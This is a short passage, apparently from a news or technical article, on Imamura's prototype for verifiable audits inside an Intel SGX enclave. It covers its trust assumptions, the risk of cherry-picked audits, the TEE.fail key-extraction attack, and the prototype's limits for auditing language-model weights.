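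The verifier no longer has to trust the vendor to report the score accurately, but it does have to trust the processor's maker and the audit program, which must be public. A vendor could still run many audits and show only the best, so Imamura advises users to specify the required tests in advance. He also cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts signing keys from current processors with equipment costing under a thousand dollars, and recommends that a neutral party host the audit machine.

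The prototype only runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel SGX enclave, an area of memory protected for a single program. Imamura describes the language model case only as an example, so nobody yet knows how long such an audit would take for 140 GB of weights or how well it would work with a production server.
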